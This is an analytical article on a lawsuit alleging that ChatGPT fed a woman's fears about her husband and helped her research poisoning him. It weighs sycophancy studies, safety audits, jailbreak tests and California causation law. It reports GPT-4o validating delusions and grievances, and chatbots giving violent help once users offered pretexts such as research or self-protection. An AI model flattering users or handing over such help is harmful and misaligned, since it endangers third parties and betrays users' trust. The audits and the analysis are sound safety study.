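| State of mind | Mainly suicide and self-harm; crisis lines | Also psychosis, mania and emotional reliance; rerouting to other models |
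| What the user asks | Usage rules and refusals | Usage rules, refusals and partial answers that omit dangerous details |
| How conversations change | Weaker protection in long conversations; human review of some flagged threats | Review that includes past behavior; plans to end violent chats and pause accounts |

### OpenAI's published figures

OpenAI published its most detailed figures on October 27, 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group would be roughly 560,000 people and each of the others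 roughly 1.2 million. The groups can overlap.

These are estimates of how common the signs were. They don't measure what share of people in trouble OpenAI's systems detected, because that would require an independent count of people in trouble. The company also measured how often its models responded as intended in test conversations it chose for their difficulty.

| Subject of the conversation | Acceptable responses, August 2025 version of GPT-5 | Acceptable responses, October 2025 version | Clinicians' estimate of the reduction in bad responses compared with GPT-4o |
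|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The improved model did much worse in the clinicians' review than in the automated scoring. In difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, it gave 39 percent fewer bad responses than GPT-4o, which is still 61 percent as many. Clinicians reading the same response agreed on whether it was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

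None of these figures covers users who plan to hurt someone else, so they can't show how often ChatGPT would recognize a conversation like the one Gates alleges, either in 2025 or after the improvements.

Detecting a danger also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the family's claim that OpenAI never stopped the conversations, even though it used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If those allegations are true, a user who closely matched the profile of a vulnerable person still wasn't effectively protected. Cheryl Gates's apparent normality may therefore have made less difference than her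 husband implied.

### The alleged conversation, stage by stage

The table applies each type of safeguard to the conversation as Gates describes it. "Now" refers to the safeguards of December 2026. The entries are judgments based on OpenAI's descriptions of its systems, because nobody has published a test using the actual messages.

| Stage | Who she was | Her state of mind | What she asked | Change over time |
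|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work and household questions | No action | No action | No action | No action |
| Complaints about the marriage | No action | Unlikely in 2025, possible now | No action | Unlikely in 2025, possible now |
| Fear of being poisoned | No action | Unlikely in 2025, possible now | Action possible on some details | Unlikely in 2025, possible now |
| Question about an autopsy | No action | Unlikely | Action possible | Unlikely in 2025, more likely now |
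| The alleged plan | No action | Unlikely | Should have acted in 2025 and now | Action possible in 2025, more likely now |

The **work questions** gave OpenAI no reason to intervene. A system that found something suspicious in them would find something suspicious in almost everyone.

The marital complaints are harder to assess because the beliefs that Gates calls delusions, about spying and abandonment, were not obviously false. GPT-4o was poor at challenging even obvious delusions. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* cites tests by researcher Vie McCoy in which the model affirmed delusional or mystical beliefs 68 percent of the time.

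OpenAI's October 2025 announcement gave the example of a user who believes that aircraft are flying over the house and stealing their thoughts. A chatbot can reject that belief from general knowledge, but it cannot check whether a particular husband is reading his wife's messages or talking to a divorce lawyer. James Gates works in cybersecurity, so a fear that he was monitoring his wife would not have sounded absurd.

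The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the standard American guide to psychiatric diagnosis, describes a persecutory form of delusional disorder in which people may believe that someone is spying on them, cheating them or poisoning them. Apart from the delusion and its effects, they may function fairly normally. This is not evidence that Cheryl Gates had the disorder, but it means that her ability to hold a professional job would not have ruled it out, and that the content of her messages could not have settled the question.

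ChatGPT could have avoided making matters worse without deciding whether the accusations were true. OpenAI said in its August 4 post that ChatGPT should help users think through whether to leave a partner, not decide for them. That approach would also suit accusations against a spouse. The chatbot could acknowledge that the user was frightened, point out that it had heard only one side, and ask what else might explain the husband's behavior. OpenAI announced the new approach more than three weeks after James Gates first fell ill.

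Her state of mind matters much less once she was allegedly planning to poison her husband. If ChatGPT gave her operational details, as he claims, it failed to make an ordinary refusal, which didn't require OpenAI to know that she was distressed, deluded or dependent on the chatbot. In that case, either GPT-4o didn't recognize the request as harmful, perhaps because she had said earlier that she was protecting herself, or it recognized the harm and answered anyway. The full logs might show which of these happened.

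Fortune (2025) reports that Stein-Erik Soelberg's publicly available chats, by contrast, contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. On that evidence, refusals would not have helped, so protecting his mother, Suzanne Adams, depended on recognizing his delusions. Better refusals alone might have protected James Gates but not Adams.

### Why a fear of being poisoned is hard to handle

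Cheryl Gates allegedly told a chatbot that her spouse might poison her. At least three kinds of people could say this, possibly in exactly the same words: someone whose spouse really is dangerous, someone with a sincere but false fear, and someone planning a poisoning who wants a respectable reason for asking about poison.

Some spouses are dangerous. In July 2025, the month James Gates fell ill, a Colorado jury convicted a dentist, James Craig, of murdering his wife, Angela, with poison. She had texted him that she felt drugged. Prosecutors showed that he had searched online to find out whether an autopsy could detect a poison. If Angela Craig had asked a chatbot whether her husband could be poisoning her, a refusal to answer or a suggestion that she was paranoid might have deprived her of a chance to get help.

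People can also have sincere but false fears. According to WTOP, ChatGPT affirmed Soelberg's belief that his mother and a friend had tried to poison him with psychedelic drugs through his car's vents, but Soelberg was the one who became dangerous. A chatbot that automatically affirms any report of poisoning can therefore put the accused person at risk.

In the first draft of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI anticipated that users might give false reasons for a request. In one example, the model refuses a user who asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting but answers a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for. The answer is roughly what the thief wanted, so a thief could get it by posing as a shopkeeper. OpenAI could reasonably accept that risk for petty theft, because many shopkeepers benefit and the losses are small, but it is much harder to accept when someone could die.

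Researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) posed as 13-year-olds and found that they could often get around ChatGPT's refusals by claiming the information was for a presentation or a friend. They also collected 1,200 responses to prompts about subjects such as self-harm and drugs, and classed 53 percent as harmful. The organization campaigns for stricter regulation and chose prompts likely to expose failures, so the percentage can't be applied to ordinary conversations. The ease of getting around refusals is still relevant to this case, because self-protection is a more sympathetic excuse than a school presentation.

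Here too, ChatGPT could describe the symptoms that need urgent treatment and give contact details for poison control and a domestic violence hotline without deciding who was telling the truth. A person whose fear was false would then reach someone who could examine the evidence.

The most difficult question is how someone might hide a poison, which screenshots in the complaint reportedly show ChatGPT answering. A frightened spouse would have good reason to ask, since knowing what to look for might prevent a poisoning. But she could protect herself by refusing food her husband had prepared and by getting medical tests, neither of which requires knowing how he would hide the poison. OpenAI could therefore have withheld that answer without putting people in danger at much greater risk.

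Refusing every question about poison would have a bigger downside, because someone who has worked up the courage to describe an abusive marriage may take an abrupt refusal as a sign that nobody will believe her. This is one reason to prefer the partial answers that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.

The stated reason had begun to fit less well by the time of the autopsy question. That question was a reason for more caution than ChatGPT reportedly showed, though it isn't proof of bad intent, since a person who fears being murdered might ask whether her killer would be caught.

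### Whether Cheryl Gates was a vulnerable user

James Gates's remark is in some tension with his complaint. If ChatGPT amplified his wife's delusions for months, then she was vulnerable in the ordinary sense by the summer of 2025, whatever she had been like in January. The remark and the complaint are consistent only if "the mold" refers to how she seemed at first.

The category could be widened to include people like her. Marital breakdown would be an obvious addition, since it can bring fear, loneliness and sudden money problems. But the United States alone has more than 600,000 divorces a year, and hardly any involve a poisoning. Adding everyone in an unhappy marriage would do almost nothing to help a company identify who is dangerous. It might still justify changing ChatGPT's tone, so that it is slower to confirm a user's worst suspicions about a spouse.

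Another response is that anyone can become vulnerable. *The Myth of the "Normal User"* argues that developers design for an imaginary person who is always stable, alert and socially connected. If Brooks's account is accurate, his case supports this view, because two years of uneventful use would have made him look like a safe customer. OpenAI has also moved from relying on fixed characteristics such as age toward looking for signs that can appear in any adult's conversations.

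This is probably the best reading for the echo chamber part of Gates's case, and it makes the alleged harm easier to foresee. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) notes that OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that the model had become too sycophantic. By July, then, the company knew that the model behind ChatGPT could agree too readily with users, and it could have foreseen that such a chatbot might inflame a marital dispute without considering Cheryl Gates ill.

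The weakness of this reading is that protection still depends on the user's condition. If she was lying about her fear and thinking clearly, even a perfect detector of delusion and dependence would have found nothing, and her husband would have been in the same danger. Treating mental illness as a sign of danger to others would also wrongly burden many people. Jeffrey Swanson, a researcher at Duke University, has estimated that eliminating schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and major depression would reduce violence in the United States by only about 4 percent.

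Measuring a user's vulnerability helps protect non-users mainly when a false belief about another person is driving the danger, as it allegedly was with Soelberg. Otherwise, a safeguard should check whether an answer would help someone injure another person, and whether the conversation is leading the user to see a particular person as an enemy. Most of the lawsuits give companies little reason to work on protecting non-users. Brooks's lawyers, for example, ask in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for court orders to "protect other users."

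Danger to others is especially hard to measure because a chatbot's only information about the other person comes from the user. In the messages made public so far, Cheryl Gates described herself as the person at risk and her husband as the possible poisoner. A system that searched those messages for an endangered spouse would probably have identified her as the one in danger. To protect James Gates at that point, ChatGPT had to withhold information that would help either spouse poison the other.

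## Whether ChatGPT made harm to Gates more likely

To win damages, James Gates has to show that ChatGPT's answers made a difference to what happened to him, not just that they were as bad as he says. Experiments can help answer whether a chatbot's answers can lead one person to injure another, which is called general causation. Whether Cheryl Gates's conversations with ChatGPT contributed to her husband's illness is a question of specific causation. It depends on evidence from the couple's marriage, little of which is public.

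No experiment has measured whether a chatbot makes attempted murder more likely, and no ethics board would approve one. The closest research concerns ordinary quarrels.

### Experiments on ordinary quarrels

In the most relevant experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it for eight rounds with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, the model Gates blames. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the chatbot. According to an earlier draft of the paper (2025), they told one version to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

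Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point (25 percent) more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10 percent less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behavior.

Another 1,605 people took part in two experiments about imagined conflicts. They read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged one person to be in the wrong, imagined being that person, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. The effects were larger here. Approval raised participants' sense of being right by 62 percent in one experiment and 43 percent in the other, and lowered their willingness to make amends by 28 and 21 percent. Participants' messages to the other person in the dispute contained an apology or an admission of fault in 75 percent of cases after disapproval and 50 percent after approval.

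Some details of the study help Gates. The effects remained after Cheng and colleagues accounted for age, personality and attitudes to AI, so he can argue that flattery could affect his wife without proving that she was mentally ill. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its influence on their judgment. The flattering chatbot also approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did, so the study tested a realistic amount of flattery.

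The main weakness is that the other version disapproved of whatever the person had done, so part of the gap between the groups could come from criticism making people humbler. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. But a court has to ask what Cheryl Gates would have believed if ChatGPT had answered her carefully, or if she had never used it, and a chatbot that always disapproves is a poor substitute for either.

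The researchers also chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid upsetting people, and being unwilling to apologize is very different from wanting to poison someone. They measured only opinions and intentions, immediately after a single conversation. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments and found that medium-to-large changes in intentions produced only small-to-medium changes in behavior.

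Other experiments suggest that chatbots can move beliefs in either direction. Steve Rathje and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) that short conversations with flattering chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the change lasted at least two months. A carefully designed chatbot might therefore have calmed Cheryl Gates's alleged suspicions instead of feeding them.

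An expert witness could therefore credibly testify that a flattering chatbot can harden a grievance against another person, but could not say how often a hardened grievance leads to violence, because these studies didn't measure that.

### The "echo chamber" claim

James Gates's complaint alleges that ChatGPT both echoed what Cheryl Gates already thought and strengthened it. The Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* quotes the complaint's allegation that the chatbot was "feeding" her "increasing mistrust."

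The way a chatbot works makes this plausible. When a user describes a suspicion and the model writes a reply that treats it as true, both messages become part of the text from which the model produces its next reply. An early, unchallenged assumption can therefore affect every later reply in the conversation. ChatGPT's memory feature could carry some of this content into later conversations.

ChatGPT also had only one spouse's account of the marriage. A friend who hears complaints about a husband may have only one side too, but the friend may have met him, may remember a different version of the story from last month, and may eventually say they have heard enough. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely than critical ones to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's perspective. For someone in James Gates's position, that omission may matter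 more than the flattery.

The full chat logs could show whether ChatGPT echoed the fears of Gates's wife or amplified them. A reader could check who first mentioned spying, who first mentioned poison, and whether her language grew more certain after ChatGPT's replies. If she introduced every idea and ChatGPT only expressed sympathy, OpenAI could argue that she would have reached the same conclusions alone. Gates's claim would be much stronger if ChatGPT suggested new reasons to fear him.

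The lawsuit over Suzanne Adams's death contains a clearer example of amplification. According to Fortune, it alleges that ChatGPT affirmed Stein-Erik Soelberg's belief that a printer was a surveillance device, then told him of the people supposedly watching him, "They're terrified of what happens if you succeed." That reply allegedly expanded the conspiracy he had described. The published excerpts of Cheryl Gates's chats include approval of her questions but nothing comparable about her husband.

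Some of her suspicions may also have been correct. The Daily Pioneer describes the marriage as heading for divorce, so a fear that he was planning to leave her was not strange. ChatGPT can make a quarrel worse by agreeing with a true belief, but that would be hard to call feeding a delusion. James Gates will need to say which of her beliefs were false and show that ChatGPT strengthened them.

### GPT-4o's record of flattery

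OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and users quickly noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In a May 2 explanation, OpenAI said the model had aimed to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions," among other things.

OpenAI traced the problem partly to changes in training, including a new reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It thought that together these changes had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because its scores looked good and users in a trial liked it. At that time, none of the checks OpenAI used to decide on a release tested specifically for sycophancy.

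This evidence doesn't prove that the model was still behaving that way in July. The worst version was available for only a few days, and OpenAI can say that it found and fixed the fault more than two months before James Gates fell ill.

His best answer is that the fault was older than the update. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the update, and found it excessively agreeable. So returning to an earlier version would have removed the most extreme flattery, but the model would still have been too agreeable.

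Other companies' chatbots had the same problem. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others sided with the writer, on average, in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone or forging a signature. The typical model clearly approved or disapproved in its replies to about 1,400 of them, and on average the models endorsed the action in 47 percent of those clear replies.

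OpenAI can argue that if every major chatbot flattered its users, GPT-4o was no worse than the rest of the industry. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not proof, because a whole industry can be careless. The comparison also doesn't show that flattery was harmless.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on a test designed to provoke them. OpenAI wrote the test itself, and a chatbot can do well on it while still taking one spouse's side over months of conversation. The company has since released several newer models, so neither its figures nor those of Cheng and colleagues describe the ChatGPT that people use in December 2026.

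### Audits of help with violence

Flattery could have affected what Cheryl Gates believed about her husband. James Gates also alleges that ChatGPT gave her practical help, and several organizations have tested whether chatbots will give such help.

The most relevant test took place in June and early July 2025, almost exactly when the police say she began her research. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to test each other's models, and Anthropic used an automated system that posed as a user and tried to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and a related model, GPT-4.1, often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks. Sometimes the simulated user had to ask repeatedly or give a flimsy excuse, such as saying the request was for research.

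This result makes the alleged failure much more believable. However, Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and it tested the models through a developer's connection, without all of ChatGPT's protections. It also did not report what percentage of requests GPT-4o answered, so the test can't show how likely the model was to answer Cheryl Gates.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran a broader audit with CNN in late 2025 and published it in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios involving school shootings, assassinations and bombings. They first hinted at violent intentions, then asked about targets and weapons. Eight of the ten chatbots they tested usually helped. Perplexity helped every time, and ChatGPT helped in 61 percent of cases. Anthropic's Claude refused about two-thirds of the time.

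In October 2025 NBC News asked OpenAI's models about explosives and other weapons, using a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards. Two models that anyone can download answered 97 percent of 250 requests. The smaller GPT-5-mini answered about half, but the main GPT-5 model refused all 20 it received.

| Audit | What it tested | What the testers asked about | Share that got help |
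|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer 2025 | OpenAI models, including GPT-4o | Many kinds of misuse, including attack planning | "Often," with no overall percentage |
| NBC News, October 2025 | Several OpenAI models, but not mainly GPT-4o | Explosives and other weapons, using a jailbreak | From none to 97%, depending on the model |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, March 2026 | Ten chatbots | Public attacks, in 18 scenarios | 61% for ChatGPT, 100% for Perplexity |

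None of these audits tested how chatbots respond to a spouse who says she is afraid of being poisoned. Refusing her would have been harder than refusing a boy who hints at a school shooting, so the rates of help could be higher for someone like her. But a chatbot could also have given her a safe answer, such as the number for poison control, and the auditors might not have counted that as help.

The audits also measured only what the chatbots wrote. A dangerous answer may have no effect because the reader was only curious, already knew the facts or was never going to act. The audits therefore show that GPT-4o and its competitors could give a violent person information, but not how much more violence resulted.

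### From a general risk to one illness

Even good evidence about people in general would not establish what happened in this marriage. Courts have faced this problem most often in cases about drugs and chemicals. If using a product multiplies the risk of an injury by *r*, the chance that the product caused a particular user's injury is roughly (*r* − 1) ÷ *r*. A product that raises the risk by a quarter (*r* = 1.25) would account for only one in five such injuries among its users. The chance reaches one half only if the product doubles the risk.

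The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning under California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. Their experts could say at most that the drug might have caused the defects. The court held that this was not enough without evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

Nobody has calculated *r* for chatbots and violence. The 25 percent increase that Cheng and colleagues found can't be used instead, because it is a change in how people rated themselves, not in how many of them hurt someone.

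Gates doesn't need that number if he has good evidence about his own case. The families in *Daubert* relied on statistics because a birth defect doesn't show what caused it. It can be possible to trace where a plan came from, especially when the person who allegedly made it typed her questions into ChatGPT and the chats were saved.

### What ChatGPT could have contributed

ChatGPT could have contributed to an attack by giving Cheryl Gates a motive, a method or confidence that she would not get caught. The evidence differs for each, as does OpenAI's best argument that she would have had it without ChatGPT.

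Her **motive** is the hardest to trace to ChatGPT, because her marriage may have been in trouble before she asked ChatGPT about it. CBS News, citing court documents reviewed by a local television station, reports allegations that she stalked her husband, broke his window and put a tracking device on his vehicle. No court has found that she did any of this, and no published account says ChatGPT suggested it. If a jury believed the allegations, OpenAI could argue that her hostility did not depend on ChatGPT.

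James Gates can reply that ChatGPT need not have caused her anger. Very few people who are angry with a spouse ever poison them, so he would have to show that months of agreement from ChatGPT made an ordinary grievance much more dangerous. The best evidence would be messages in which she expressed doubt. If she wrote that she might be imagining things, and ChatGPT told her she was not, a jury could conclude that a better answer might have changed what followed.

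The method is easier to trace. If the list of substances on the handwritten note matches an answer in the chat logs, that would link ChatGPT to a written plan far more directly than any psychological study could. But the match wouldn't show that the note was written before either alleged poisoning, because the published accounts don't date it and Gates found it after both.

OpenAI would say that Cheryl Gates could have found the same facts elsewhere, as it said about the Florida State gunman. A search engine might have been enough, particularly for basic facts about a garden shrub. She worked as an occupational therapist, but that job involves helping children with everyday skills and doesn't usually require much knowledge of drugs.

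Researchers have tested how much chatbots help people who already have the internet, but on tasks related to biological weapons. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a study of 100 biology experts and students in which those with GPT-4 and the internet did only slightly better than those with the internet alone, a difference that could have been due to chance. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that people using its newer Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on a similar planning task as people with only the internet. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the model. It probably also depends on the subject, and a chatbot has less to add to a household poisoning because it requires much less expertise than a biological weapon.

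OpenAI's argument about public information would be much weaker if the logs contain the alleged "personalized plan," because a search engine in mid-2025 would not normally have tailored its results to one husband.

The ChatGPT exchange the press has quoted most, about oleander, may also concern the wrong substance. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's warrant mentions prescription medications and not oleander. If the police were right about what was in the drink, ChatGPT's answers in that exchange did not supply the method, though they could still matter to motive or confidence.

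The conversations about medicines matter more. Court TV's *School therapist accused of poisoning husband’s energy drink* quotes the affidavit's claim that she used ChatGPT to look for "lethal and incapacitating drug combinations" between July and September 2025. The press has published much less of those exchanges, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT refused some requests, gave general warnings or answered in full.

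ChatGPT's reported words are most troubling for their possible effect on **confidence**. Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment does. Reassuring someone that they won't be caught could therefore remove one of the main reasons not to commit a crime. When Cheryl Gates asked whether an autopsy would reveal oleander, ChatGPT reportedly called it "a critical question" and approved of her reason for asking.

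That approval may have made the subject seem respectable, but it didn't tell her she would escape. Her husband would need the rest of the answer to show that ChatGPT told her so. The note could help either side. Besides the reminder to log out of ChatGPT, it had one to "clear all convos," the Daily Pioneer reports. That suggests whoever wrote it still feared getting caught, which would weaken the idea that ChatGPT had removed that fear. But it also suggests the writer thought the conversations were incriminating.

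| Possible contribution | Best evidence for Gates | OpenAI's best reply | How strong the link looks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Messages in which his wife doubted her suspicions and ChatGPT confirmed them, if any exist | The marriage was already failing | Plausible but hard to prove |
| Method | A match between the note and ChatGPT's answers about medicines | The facts were available elsewhere | Potentially strong, if the logs match |
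| Confidence | The reply about autopsies | She asked about a different substance and still feared discovery | Weak on the published excerpts |

The dates affect all three. According to police, her research began on July 8, four days before the first alleged poisoning. That was enough time to ask a question and act on the answer, but OpenAI could argue that she had already decided to poison him. The second alleged poisoning, on August 18, came almost six weeks after the research began, so ChatGPT had much more time to contribute.

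But the later date also creates a difficulty, because GPT-5 had by then replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's standard model, though paying users could choose GPT-4o again. If Cheryl Gates was using GPT-5 by mid-August, James Gates would have to rely on GPT-4o's earlier replies to her or add claims about GPT-5. OpenAI's records should show which model produced each reply.

### Why prosecutors dropped the charges

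Gates first has to prove that someone poisoned him, and the criminal case against his wife ended without such proof. The best-supported explanation for why the case ended is insufficient evidence, a brief reason that the Daily Pioneer took from state court filings.

An iHeartRadio article on the website of 105.7 The Bull, a radio station in Augusta, Georgia, gives a fuller account. It says that prosecutors could not prove an "overt act" and that investigators cited a lack of preserved physical evidence and medical records. These details fit the rest of the story, but they need caution because the station's page labels the article "ai-assisted" and the article gives no source for them. It also cites investigators on the lack of evidence, although prosecutors decide whether to drop a case.

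If the account is right, it shows a gap in the law on attempted crimes. In North Carolina, an attempt requires an intention to commit the crime and an act that goes beyond preparation. Researching poisons, writing a list and buying equipment may all count as preparation. Some of what the police reportedly found, such as the capsule-filling kit that Fox News lists, also has innocent uses. Putting a drug in someone's drink would clearly go beyond preparation, but prosecutors would have to prove that it happened.

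Because Gates did not see a doctor after either incident, there may be no blood test from the time. The press has not reported what evidence he gave the police about the contents of his drinks. A home test would be less persuasive than a laboratory analysis of a sealed sample. If he kept a can or bottle, it is surprising that no published account mentions it.

His symptoms alone can't show that he was poisoned. Heart symptoms, jitteriness, stomach pain and confusion have many possible causes, including infections, ordinary medicines and too much caffeine. A toxicologist could say whether the symptoms fit the drugs on the note. A match would help, but it wouldn't rule out other causes.

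### Why the civil case could still succeed

Gates has to persuade nine of twelve California jurors that his account is more likely true than not, whereas a prosecutor has to persuade every juror beyond reasonable doubt. Under these different standards, a California criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of two murders in 1995, and a civil jury there found him liable for the deaths in 1997.

In his suit against OpenAI, Gates also does not have to prove that his wife meant to kill him, which the attempted murder charge did require. A person who falls ill after someone drugs him has an injury even if the goal was only to make him pass out. The second count in the warrant alleged that she intended to cause a blackout or incapacitation, and that would be enough for his claim if he could prove that ChatGPT's answers contributed to it.

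Gates may also get evidence that the police did not have. Investigators searched the couple's records, but Gates can ask OpenAI for internal warnings about the account, any content its systems flagged and the name of the model that wrote each answer. He can also hire a toxicologist and question witnesses under oath.

The civil case is harder in other ways. At a criminal trial, prosecutors could have used the handwritten note against Cheryl Gates as her own statement. She is not a defendant in this suit, so OpenAI could object that the note is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Her husband's lawyers would have to show that an exception applies, such as the one for statements of a person's intent. If she refuses to testify because her answers might incriminate her, California law forbids the jury from drawing any conclusion from her refusal.

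In the civil suit, Gates must also prove that ChatGPT played a role, which the prosecution never had to do. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 70 percent chance that something in the drink made him ill, a 70 percent chance that his wife put it there if so, and a 70 percent chance that ChatGPT contributed if both are true. Each step meets the civil standard, but the chance that all three are true is only about 34 percent. Judges normally tell jurors to consider each element separately, so Gates could win on those figures. In practice, jurors who doubt the whole story may decide that one of the steps is unproven.

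Under California law, ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in the harm if a reasonable person would think that it contributed. Its contribution must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. A jury could therefore blame Cheryl Gates for almost all of the harm and still find that ChatGPT was a substantial factor. OpenAI separately argues that her alleged crime relieves it of responsibility.

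Gates would still have to address what would have happened without ChatGPT. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the California Supreme Court described an exception for two forces that are both at work and are each enough to cause the harm, like two fires that merge and burn down a house. A search engine that the ChatGPT user never used would not fit this exception, because it was not at work. It is relevant only to guessing what she would have done if ChatGPT had refused, and Gates can respond with evidence of her actual conduct.

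Her search history could help show whether ChatGPT made the harm more likely. If she had looked up the same medicines elsewhere before asking ChatGPT, its answers would seem less important. If she consulted only ChatGPT and made her purchases within hours of its suggestions, OpenAI would struggle to call ChatGPT's contribution trivial.

### If Gates cannot prove a poisoning

A jury might believe that Cheryl Gates made a plan with ChatGPT's help but not that she carried it out. Most of her husband's case would then fail. He could not recover damages for the symptoms, because he would not have shown that ChatGPT contributed to them.

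He could still say that finding the note caused him serious distress. California has allowed people to recover for serious distress without a physical injury since *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), in which a hospital wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis and had her tell her husband to get tested. The husband sued, and the court held that the hospital owed him a duty because its mistake was plainly going to affect him too. Later decisions limited this rule to people whom the defendant had a duty to protect from distress, so Gates would have to show that OpenAI owed him that specific duty, which would be harder. OpenAI had no contact with him and never directed his wife to tell him anything.

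North Carolina also allows such claims without a physical injury, but the distress must amount to a recognized mental disorder, such as chronic depression or a phobia, so a doctor's diagnosis would matter more there. Published accounts of the complaint mention emotional harm but not whether Gates has received a diagnosis.

His financial losses would be limited too. He might claim the cost of therapy or of moving to a safer home, but OpenAI could say that the divorce would have forced one of them to move anyway. Strict liability wouldn't help him much, since it normally requires physical injury or property damage.

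Even if a plan were proved, Gates would have difficulty linking his distress to ChatGPT. Most people would be horrified to learn that a spouse had planned to poison them, whether the spouse had used a chatbot or a library book. To recover damages for that shock, Gates would have to show that there would have been no plan without ChatGPT.
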